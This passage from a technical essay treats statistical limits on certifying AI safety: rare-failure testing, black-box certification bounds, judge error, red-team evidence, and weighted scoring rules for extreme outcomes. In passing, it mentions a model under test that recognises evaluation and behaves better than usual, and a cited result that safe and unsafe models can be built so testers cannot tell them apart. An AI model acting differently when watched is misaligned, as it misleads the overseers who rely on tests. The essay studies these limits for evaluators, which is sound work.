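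They also considered two ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate the trend in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Separate teams can also write three versions of the program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli argue that showing independence at the required level would take as much testing as showing the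 low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of lasting a billion is one in a million.

Evaluators usually know something beyond the test result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they should use it, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. These are good reasons to prefer a Bayesian estimate for ordinary decisions. For extremely rare failures, however, the estimate depends almost entirely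 on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours can claim a median life of a million hours only if they more or less believed that before testing.

A good track record does not easily justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Formal proof can add confidence, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its environment, which may not match reality.

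Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Language models are somewhat easier to test too, because developers can run many copies at once. But users can also run many copies, so any given failure rate produces more failures.

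In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back and deny ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini write that as sample size stops being the main constraint, other doubts become more important, such as whether the procedure for checking each output's correctness can be trusted.

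### Averages and worst cases

A finite test can estimate a model's average harm rate without knowledge of how the model works. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 18,400 independent cases are enough to estimate any model's rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), shows how far this approach extends.

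Suppose that a model must work in m environments, such as different countries or professions, and the evaluator wants its average score in each. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m. If they overlap, one pooled test set can serve them all. To within a constant factor, the number of tests is then at most

(1 + V) ln(m/δ) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. V, the χ²-radius, measures how well the best pooled set covers the environment that it covers worst. More precisely, 1 + V is that environment's average probability ratio to the pool, the same kind of quantity as D in the bound of Mansour and colleagues. With good overlap, adding environments is cheap, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of m.

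A clean test set does not certify that a model never fails. Suppose a program takes strings of 40 bits, so it has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. One version never fails, and another fails on a block of 275,000 consecutive inputs at a random location. A tester who tries a million inputs has at least a 75% chance of missing the block, in which case both versions give identical results. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is a pass until the tester hits the block.

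Wu and colleagues use this construction to prove that no black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can reliably count the failures of every program in a broad class unless it covers a substantial share of the inputs. The faulty program can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. The result is consistent with the rule of three. A million clean inputs chosen at random show that no more than about three in a million fail, but that still allows 3.3 million failing inputs.

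The proof covers Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks. It concerns what a tester can guarantee for every program in the class, so it doesn't show that trained models have hidden failures of this kind. Knowing more about the program can make certification easy. For example, a parity function computes whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. Nobody has established a comparable property for language models.

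*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that evaluators rarely sample. It also constructs safe and unsafe models that no tester with limited computing power can tell apart. The construction uses trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse without a secret key. Within the paper's framework, examining the model's internal workings avoids these limits.

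### Trials, judges and deployment

All the calculations for clean benchmarks assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is now the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule-of-three bound rises to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

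The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do this. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

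Repeated sampling helps only if the evaluator keeps the rare results. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. Using three responses raised agreement to 95%. That may be enough to classify a model's usual behaviour, but a majority verdict discards the one harmful response in 20 that matters for the tail. Even if all 20 responses are safe, the chance of harm on that prompt could still be as high as about 14%.

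A clean result also depends on the judge that labels the responses. If a judge detects only half of the harmful responses, 520 clean labels bound the true harm rate at about 1.2%, twice the usual figure. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, the clean labels provide no bound on that kind. False alarms also become a problem in large tests. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, and people have to check them all. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically treat the label from an automated classifier or language-model judge as the truth, without calibrating it against real-world harm.

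A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses may count enough events for a benchmark to measure their rate. But the resulting bound applies to the broader category of borderline and serious responses, and the evaluator still needs evidence of how often a borderline response accompanies a serious one.

Finally, a benchmark's prompts may differ from those in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is partly by design, since most users aren't trying to cause harm. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, but the comparison doesn't measure how closely they match real attacks. The form of the exchange can also differ from deployment. Of the benchmarks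 Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges.

Coverage determines how much a mismatch between test and deployment prompts weakens the bound. If deployment makes no prompt more than ten times as likely as it was in the test, 520 clean prompts bound the deployment failure rate at 5.8%, and lowering that bound to 0.58% takes 5,200 clean prompts.

### Better tests instead of larger ones

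A larger benchmark is often an inefficient way to get more evidence. Rare-event estimators such as Angell and colleagues' need fewer samples, and evaluators can sometimes extrapolate from partial signs of failure. Kaur suggests looking for tests on which safe and unsafe models give very different results.

Let q₁ be the probability that a test finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. The evidence from n clean repetitions is

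n · |log₂[(1−q₁)/(1−q₀)]| bits

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable. That is as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts provide at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, but they show why improving a test can extend what it detects with less effort than enlarging it.

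Even when an attack campaign usually succeeds, its failure is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the campaign succeeds more often against unacceptable models than acceptable ones. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed attempts would provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one attempt in the previous example. Each attempt here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial must start without any information from the first.

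Test results can depend heavily on the testers' skill. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. They conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. With Kaur's formula, an evaluator can draw a more favourable conclusion if they know how often the procedure would have succeeded against a dangerous model.

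Measuring a test's success rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder, since it requires models known to be acceptable. A reference model with a deliberately planted fault may also be easier to catch than one with a natural fault nobody has seen. And if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual, the success rate measured on the reference model will be too high, and the clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

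## Scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes

An evaluator who cannot run a larger or better test can still change the score to give extreme outcomes more weight. The simplest way is to look only at the cases where a disaster occurred and ask which model's predictions were closest. Lerch and colleagues observe that the public often does this after financial crises and hurricanes. This method can make the best possible forecaster look worse than one who always predicts disaster.

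### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated cases. For each case, they drew a mean μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. As in the calibration simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a perfect forecaster knew μ and a second forecaster ignored it. An alarmist knew μ but shifted every forecast up by 2.5.

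| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Ignores μ | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Alarmist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The alarmist scores by far the worst over all cases but best on the top 5% of outcomes. Such outcomes usually result from both a high μ and chance, and nobody can forecast the chance part. Among cases where the outcome is 2, μ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecaster is 1.33 too low on average. The alarmist's forecasts average 3.17, which is slightly closer at 1.17 too high.

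When chance played a small enough role in the outcomes, the problem disappeared, and the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore most serious for events that are hard to predict, such as recessions and earthquakes. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

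Selecting cases by forecast rather than outcome avoids the dilemma. An evaluator can check how often storms came on days when a model gave at least a 10% chance of one. But this check alone will miss storms to which the model gave almost no chance, so the evaluator has to examine the low forecasts too.

### Why a weight on the outcome fails

A milder approach keeps every case but multiplies its score by a weight w(y) that is larger for worse outcomes. This makes any proper score improper, unless the weight is constant. If g is the true density, the expected weighted score is

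∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = c ∫ g_w(y) S(F, y) dy

where c = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy and g_w(y) = w(y) g(y) / c. The right-hand integral is the expected score in a world where outcomes follow g_w. A proper score is lowest there for a forecast of g_w, so forecasters do best by exaggerating whatever the weight emphasises. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1% and the evaluator gives it 100 times the weight of an uneventful case. The best forecast is then

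(100 × 0.01) / (100 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 50%

If uneventful cases get no weight at all, the best forecast is 100%, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) used such a weight to train a model that forecast wind speeds two days ahead at 124 British weather stations. The weight on the CRPS rose exponentially with the observed wind speed and levelled off at its 90th percentile. On test cases above that percentile, the model had a 26% better CRPS than one trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all test cases, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that percentile was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often.

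Developers of AI weather models also weight their training losses towards extremes, with mixed results. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that tripling the weight on strong radar echoes improved forecasts of them, but that heavier weighting could make the distribution of forecasts less realistic. *TailWeather* (2026) describes a correction to FourCastNet's forecasts that was trained with extra weight on places and days with extreme weather. The correction cut the error in wind speed forecasts a week ahead by 30–55%, but it made the detection of extremes worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, for reasons the experiment does not establish.

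### Scores that stay proper

One way to keep a score proper is to weight the thresholds in the CRPS and leave the outcomes alone. The threshold-weighted CRPS, or twCRPS, is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The squared term is still a Brier score. It stays proper when multiplied by a weight that does not depend on the outcome, and so does the sum of the weighted scores. The usual choice is w(z) = 1 for thresholds above some level t and 0 below it. Wessel and colleagues show that this is the same as raising every value below t to t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Cases without a disaster still affect the score, because the rule penalizes a forecast that gave a high probability of disaster when none occurred.

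The CRPS can also be written as a sum over probability levels α, using the forecast's quantiles q(α). For example, the forecast gives a 99% chance that the outcome will be below q(0.99). A weight v(α) on these levels gives the quantile-weighted CRPS:

∫ 2 (1{y < q(α)} − α) (q(α) − y) v(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

At the 99% level, an outcome 5 metres per second above the quantile receives a penalty of 9.9, and one 5 metres per second below it receives 0.1. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, point out that the region a quantile-weighted score examines depends on the forecast. On a calm day, the top 1% of the forecast may be harmless breezes. The quantile-weighted score therefore suits an evaluator who cares about surprises relative to each forecast, while the twCRPS suits one who cares about a fixed level of harm.

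The log score has two weighted versions. Write p for ∫ w(z) f(z) dz, which is the forecast probability of exceeding t when w is 1 above t and 0 below. The conditional likelihood score is

−w(y) log(f(y)/p)

and the censored likelihood score is

−w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − p)

The conditional score tests the model's forecast of how severe exceedances will be if they happen, but not of how likely they are. The censored score adds the log score for whether the outcome exceeds t, so it tests both. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends conditional scores only for events that are not rare, or with weights that are positive everywhere, because these scores are undefined when a forecast gives the region of interest zero probability. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that applying any strictly proper score, not just the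 log score, to a censored forecast gives a score that is strictly proper within the region of interest.

In the simulation with the alarmist, these scores restore the correct ranking. With t at 1.64, the average twCRPS is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the one who ignores μ and 0.575 for the alarmist. The censored likelihood scores are 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205.

Meteorologists now use the twCRPS to compare AI models with physics-based ones, for example on heavy rain in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025). Many AI weather models give a single value instead of a distribution. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores these models with a "potential" version of the twCRPS, which measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes and ignores possible miscalibration. This makes the comparison between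 models fair, but a good score does not show that the values a model predicts for extremes are accurate.

### A storm forecast scored both ways

Suppose that winds above 30 metres per second count as a storm. Two models agree that if a storm comes, the excess over 30 will follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. One gives a 2% chance of a storm each day and the other gives 0.2%. For a forecast with storm probability p and mean excess s, the twCRPS on a day without a storm is

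p²s/2

and on a day when the wind exceeds the threshold by x it is

x − 2ps(1 − e^(−x/s)) + p²s/2

The censored likelihood score is −ln(1 − p) without a storm and −ln p + ln s + x/s with one. The table gives the scores for a day without a storm and for a storm of 35 metres per second. The last column assumes that the 2% forecast is correct.

| Score | No storm, 2% forecast | No storm, 0.2% forecast | Storm, 2% forecast | Storm, 0.2% forecast | Average advantage of the 2% forecast |
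|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twCRPS | 0.00100 | 0.00001 | 4.87 | 4.99 | 0.00081 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.020 | 0.002 | 6.52 | 8.82 | 0.028 |

The conditional likelihood cannot separate the forecasts, although one of them underrates storms tenfold. The other two scores can, but the gap in twCRPS is very small, because it adds up the Brier score's squared errors in probability:

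E_G[twCRPS(F, Y)] − E_G[twCRPS(G, Y)] = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − G(z))² dz

The weight removes errors about ordinary weather from the integral, but the remaining differences between F and G are still squared. Above the threshold, F and G are both close to 1, so they can differ only by about the probability of a storm. If storms were 1,000 times rarer and the second model still underestimated their probability tenfold, the gap in twCRPS would shrink by a factor of a million, compared with about 1,000 for the gap in censored likelihood.

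The random variation in the scores shrinks along with the gap, so a small gap does not necessarily make the forecasts harder to tell apart. An evaluator needs enough days to include about 26 storms with the twCRPS, or about 11 with the censored likelihood, for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. The number of storms needed hardly changes when storms become 1,000 times rarer, but waiting for that many takes 1,000 times as long.

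The square matters more when someone reads a low score as reassurance. The correct forecast has an expected twCRPS of 0.0990, and the forecast that underrates storms tenfold has 0.0998. Nobody could tell from the second number alone that anything was wrong. Even an evaluator who knew the gap would learn little. If the outcome is a harm H that can exceed t by at most R, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a gap of ε into a bound on the error in expected harm above the threshold:

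|E_G[(H − t)₊] − E_F[(H − t)₊]| ≤ √(Rε)

Here (H − t)₊ is the excess over t, or zero if there is none. In the storm example, with R = 50 metres per second, the bound is 0.20. The true expected excess is 0.10, so a forecast that left storms out entirely would still satisfy the bound.

### Whether weighting helps to tell models apart

Weighted scores ignore much of the data, which can cost an evaluator statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Lerch and colleagues explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose that two fully specified distributions, with densities f₀ and f₁, compete to explain independent observations, and that one of them is true. At any given rate of false alarms, the most powerful test compares

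Σ log f₁(yᵢ) − Σ log f₀(yᵢ)

with a fixed cutoff. This is the difference between the two models' total log scores, without any weights. No weighted score can beat it in this setting, even if the evaluator cares only about the tail, because ordinary outcomes also carry information about which distribution is true.

Simulations supported the theory. The data came from a normal distribution, and the rival forecast was a Student t distribution with the same variance but heavier tails. The researchers enlarged the sample as they moved the threshold outwards, so that about five observations always fell in the tail. At extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score had much higher power than any of the weighted scores.

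They then designed a comparison to suit weighted scores, using two forecasts that differed only for outcomes above zero, neither of which matched the true distribution. When the true distribution was normal, the forecasts were a heavy-tailed distribution and an equal mixture of that distribution and the normal. As the threshold rose, the twCRPS and the censored likelihood favoured the mixture, the better forecast, more and more often. But when the true distribution was heavy-tailed and the forecasts were the mixture and the normal, the same scores increasingly favoured the normal, the worse one.

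The storm example shows why. On a day without a storm, the forecast of 0.2% scores better than the forecast of 2% under both the twCRPS and the censored likelihood, so it also scores better over any sample without storms, whether or not it is correct. Even if the true chance is 2% a day, 13% of 100-day samples will contain no storms. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the weighted scores did well with normal data for the same reason, since the better forecast there also had the lighter tail. The unweighted scores did better with heavy-tailed data because the forecasts also differed at moderate outcomes, where there were many observations.

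Holzmann and Klar reply that the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to a different question. An evaluator who cares only about the tail wants to know which model is better there, even if that model is poor elsewhere. They prove that, for this purpose, the censored likelihood gives a more powerful one-sided test than any other score that depends only on the forecasts in the region of interest. In one of their simulations, the truth was normal, one forecast had too heavy a left tail, and the other had too heavy a right tail. The two forecasts were equally good under the unweighted scores, which favoured the one with the correct right tail only about 2.5% of the time, as often as expected by chance. Scores weighted towards the right tail detected the difference much more often, although the conditional likelihood no longer did so at high thresholds, where few observations remained. *Evaluating forecasts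 for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) found a similar benefit for forecasts of several quantities at once, where most of the weighted scores could distinguish two forecasts that the unweighted scores could not.

Real data can behave like this too. Holzmann and Klar compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns, one with symmetric tails and one with skewed tails. Over 1,525 days, the ordinary log score showed no significant difference between them (the test statistic was −0.39, and values beyond about ±2 are significant). The censored likelihood favoured the skewed model for the larger losses, at 2.38, but leaned towards the symmetric one for gains, at −1.93. These differences, which would matter to a risk manager, cancelled out in the average over all days.

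In practice every model is imperfect, so Holzmann and Klar's question is usually closer to the one a safety evaluator asks. But their result provides no information about a region with no observations. Allen also notes that a weighted score may have less statistical power overall, but that any difference it finds is easier to interpret.

A study of American economic forecasts by Lerch and colleagues illustrates both the dilemma and the drawback of weighting. It compared four models of quarterly growth and inflation over 106 quarters from 1985 to 2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model that allowed volatility to change over time had a better CRPS (0.292) than a simpler model with constant volatility (0.330). On the 10% or so of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model appeared slightly better on the CRPS and clearly better on the log score (1.63 to 2.02). Even more strangely,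 on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models had a better CRPS when forecasting four quarters ahead than when forecasting the current quarter.

The changing-volatility model again scored better on the twCRPS for weak growth, by 0.052 to 0.062. The twCRPS generally gave weaker statistical evidence of differences between models than the ordinary CRPS did. Here it mainly confirmed that the model that was better overall was also better in the tail.

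### Errors at different scales

Evaluators often average a weighted score over places or domains where extremes differ in size. Suppose a second, more exposed site has storms just as often as the first, but the average excess over its threshold is 10 metres per second rather than 5. If a model underestimates the probability of a storm tenfold at both sites, the gap in twCRPS is 0.00081 at the first and 0.00162 at the second, while the gap in censored likelihood is 0.028 at both. An average twCRPS therefore gives the exposed site twice as much influence by default.

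Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, give a name to the property that the twCRPS lacks. A score is locally tail-scale invariant if a small error, measured in proportion to the local scale, costs the same at every scale when the score is applied to the distribution above a high threshold. They prove that the censored likelihood has this property. So does a scaled version of the twCRPS, which for a threshold t and with lower scores being better is

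E|X_t − y_t| / E|X_t − X′_t| + ½ log E|X_t − X′_t|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and the subscript t means that values below t are replaced by t. Dividing by the forecast's spread removes the effect of scale, and the logarithm stops a forecaster from improving the score by exaggerating that spread. In a simulation with two sites, one with twice the scale of the other, the average twCRPS responded more to errors at the larger-scale site, while the scaled version responded about equally to errors at both.

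Invariance is not always desirable. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue for it where people have built for local conditions, because a moderate storm at a sheltered site then does as much damage as a severe one at an exposed site. If the outcome is a measure of harm, such as deaths or dollars lost, an evaluator may want sites with greater harm to count for more.

### Training on weighted scores

A developer can train a model on a weighted score if the score measures what matters. After showing that an improper weight does harm, Wessel and colleagues trained their wind forecasts on the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS). With the threshold at the 80th percentile of wind speed, the twCRPS on new data improved by an average of 0.8% compared with ordinary training. At the 90th percentile, it improved by 1.3% on average and by up to about 2.5% in some groups of stations.

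These gains came with worse forecasts of ordinary winds. Training above the 90th percentile worsened the overall CRPS by 3.6% for one family of distributions and by 2.9% for the other. Each family has only a few parameters, and the values that best fit the tail differ from those that best fit the rest. This conflict would disappear with unlimited data and a family that contained the true distribution, because the true distribution minimises both scores.

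Developers can reduce the trade-off by combining the scores. Adding 20 times the twCRPS to the ordinary CRPS kept nearly all of the tail improvement for the first family and reduced the overall loss from 3.6% to 1.6%. This combination is also a twCRPS, with a weight of 21 above the threshold and 1 below. Developers can also train two models and average their forecast distributions, which lets users change the balance without retraining.

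Models did well near the threshold they were trained for, but all of them got worse near the 99th percentile, where improvement would matter most. Training on individual stations did little to improve the twCRPS, and training for higher thresholds required data from more stations.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can change very little when tail behaviour changes a lot. The researchers forecast British winds three days ahead, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. For a simple model, adding five times the twCRPS to the training loss improved the twCRPS on new data by only 0.12%, but it improved tail calibration, the agreement between forecast and observed exceedances, by 45%. The overall CRPS worsened by 0.09% and overall calibration by 14%. Penalising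 tail miscalibration directly improved tail calibration by 65%, but worsened the CRPS by 4.8% and overall calibration by 187%. The researchers also tested two kinds of neural network, which were no better calibrated in the tail under ordinary training.

Training on a score does not guarantee the best results on that score. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a pretrained model for tabular data on several proper scores. A version trained on one score sometimes did worse on that score than a version trained on another. A developer therefore has to measure tail performance on new data, whatever the training loss was.

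### Choosing the threshold and the weight

The choice of threshold can determine which model scores better. Holzmann and Klar also compared two models of the S&P 500's daily returns, one with normal tails and one with heavier tails. Over all days, the heavier-tailed model did clearly better on the log score, with a test statistic of 3.31. On the 14% of days with the largest gains, the normal-tailed model did clearly better on the conditional likelihood, with a statistic of −3.85. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing such results can usually find one that makes their model look better. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the user of the forecasts, rather than the forecaster, choose the weight. For an AI system that could harm the public, this suggests that a regulator or someone else who represents the people at risk should choose the weight, and has to do so before the test.

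With the twCRPS, choosing the unit of harm also sets the weight given to different outcomes. If the outcome is a number of deaths, the thresholds between 1,000 and 10,000 get 100 times as much total weight as those between 10 and 100. If it is the logarithm of the number of deaths, the two ranges get the same weight. Neither choice is neutral, and the right one can't be determined statistically. The censored likelihood avoids this particular problem because changing the unit alters the scores of the two models being compared by the same amount.

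A user's natural choice of threshold is the level of harm that they most want to avoid. But if no case in the test reached that level, the twCRPS reduces to

∫ (1 − F(z))² dz, with z running from t upwards

and the censored likelihood score to −log(1 − p). Both are lowest for a model that calls the disaster impossible. A weighted score with its threshold above all the data therefore rewards the very error that the evaluator is trying to detect.

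The threshold has to be low enough that some test cases exceed it. Detecting a tenfold underestimate in the storm example took between 11 and 26 such cases. In a test with 520 cases, that would put the threshold between about the 95th and 98th percentiles of harm. An evaluator can choose the threshold by counting exceedances in earlier data, and can report the scores at several thresholds. The evaluator can also give some weight to ordinary outcomes so that the comparison doesn't depend on a handful of cases.

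This tests the models on moderate harms. The model that does better on these may not do better on harms that nobody has observed, because that depends on how the tail continues beyond the data. No proper score can determine this by itself, whatever weights the evaluator chooses.

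## Why no proper scoring rule identifies the tail, and how tail calibration is checked instead

Statisticians use a number called the tail index, ξ, to describe how a tail continues beyond the data. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. At ξ = 0.5, for example, doubling a high threshold makes exceedances about four times rarer. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off roughly like an exponential. For an exponential distribution, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 times the mean makes exceedances about 22,000 times rarer. If ξ is negative, the outcome has a maximum.

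Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that comparing expected scores cannot, in general, identify the right tail index. A forecast can have a much heavier tail than the true distribution and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. The result covers every proper score whose expected values are finite, including weighted scores.

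### The theorem and its proof

Write L(F, G) for the expected score of a forecast F when outcomes follow G, so that propriety means L(G, G) ≤ L(F, G). Let G be the truth and H any distribution with a higher tail index. For every ε > 0, however small, there is a forecast F with

ξ(F) = ξ(H) > ξ(G)  and  L(F, G) − L(G, G) ≤ ε

To construct this forecast, mix a small share λ of H into the truth:

F_λ = (1 − λ)G + λH

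Far enough into the tail, almost all exceedances come from H, however small its share. The tail index of F_λ therefore jumps to that of H as soon as λ is above zero and stays there.

The expected score has no such jump. Suppose for a moment that outcomes follow F_λ. A share 1 − λ of them come from G and the rest from H, so

L(F_λ, F_λ) = (1 − λ) L(F_λ, G) + λ L(F_λ, H)

Propriety now applies twice. Since F_λ is the true distribution of these outcomes, it scores no worse than G does, which means that L(F_λ, F_λ) is at most (1 − λ) L(G, G) + λ L(G, H). And since no forecast of outcomes from H beats H itself, L(F_λ, H) is at least L(H, H). Substituting both and rearranging gives

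L(F_λ, G) − L(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [L(G, H) − L(H, H)]

The bracketed term is the penalty for forecasting G when H is true. It does not depend on λ, so we can make the gap smaller than any ε by choosing a small enough λ.

This forecast exaggerates the extremes. Safety evaluators usually worry about the reverse, where the truth contains a small heavy-tailed share and the model, G, misses it. Propriety gives almost the same limit:

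L(G, F_λ) − L(F_λ, F_λ) ≤ λ · [L(G, H) − L(H, H)]

This is because G is the best forecast for the G share, and on the H share another forecast can improve on it by at most the bracketed term.

### A heavy tail in one case in a million

Suppose the harm from each use of a system follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, except in one case in a million. In those cases it follows a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), the standard model for outcomes above a high threshold, with shape ξ = 0.5 and scale 1, so the harm exceeds x with probability (1 + x/2)⁻². The developer's model assumes the exponential distribution for every case.

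On the heavy-tailed cases, the expected log score is 2 nats for the exponential distribution and 1.5 nats for the generalized Pareto distribution, a difference of 0.5 nats. Multiplying this difference by one in a million gives an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats on the model's excess log loss.

| Quantity | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean harm | 1 | 1.000001 |
| Level exceeded once in 1,000 cases | 6.91 | 6.91 |
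| Average harm in the worst 1 in 1,000 cases | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Probability of exceeding 10 | 1 in 22,026 | 1 in 22,013 |
| Probability of exceeding 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 97 million |
| Probability of exceeding 30 | 1 in 10.7 trillion | 1 in 256 million |
| Level exceeded once in a billion cases | 20.7 | 61.2 |
| Average harm in the worst 1 in a billion cases | 21.7 | 124.5 |

The model is almost exactly right up to a level of 10, but it understates the probability of harm above 30 by a factor of about 42,000. With a million uses a day, harm above 30 would occur about once every 256 days, while the model predicts it once every 29,000 years. In a test of 100,000 cases, there is a 90% chance that no case comes from the heavy-tailed share, and the data then follow the model's distribution exactly.

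Weighting the score towards the tail makes little difference. With the threshold at 30, the gap is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats in the censored likelihood.

The guarantee from excess log loss still holds here. By the bound of Chen and colleagues, outcomes whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of 42,000 make up at most one case in 19 million. But the bound does not limit how severe those cases are, which depends on the tail index.

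### Why nobody can elicit the tail index

An evaluator could instead ask forecasters for the tail index alone and score it against the outcomes. This works for many properties of a distribution, such as the mean. Squared error is lowest on average when a forecaster reports the mean, so the mean is elicitable, meaning that it uniquely minimises some expected score.

The tail index is not elicitable, because of the same jump. Brehmer and Strokorb define a max-functional as a property T that takes the larger of two values whenever two distributions mix:

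T((1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)) for every λ strictly between 0 and 1

Max-functionals include the tail index of power-law distributions, the largest possible outcome, and a standard measure of how strongly two quantities reach extremes together.

No score can elicit the tail index, which would require the true index to always have a strictly better expected score than any other report. Suppose some score did, and take two distributions with indices of 0.25 and 0.5. A report of 0.25 has the better expected score for outcomes from the lighter-tailed distribution, and a report of 0.5 for outcomes from the heavier-tailed one. Now mix the two and gradually raise the heavier-tailed distribution's share from 0 to 1. The gap between the two reports' expected scores changes steadily from favouring 0.25 to favouring 0.5, so they tie at some share in between. But the mixture's true index is 0.5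 at any share above 0, so a tie contradicts the assumption that the true index always has the strictly better expected score.

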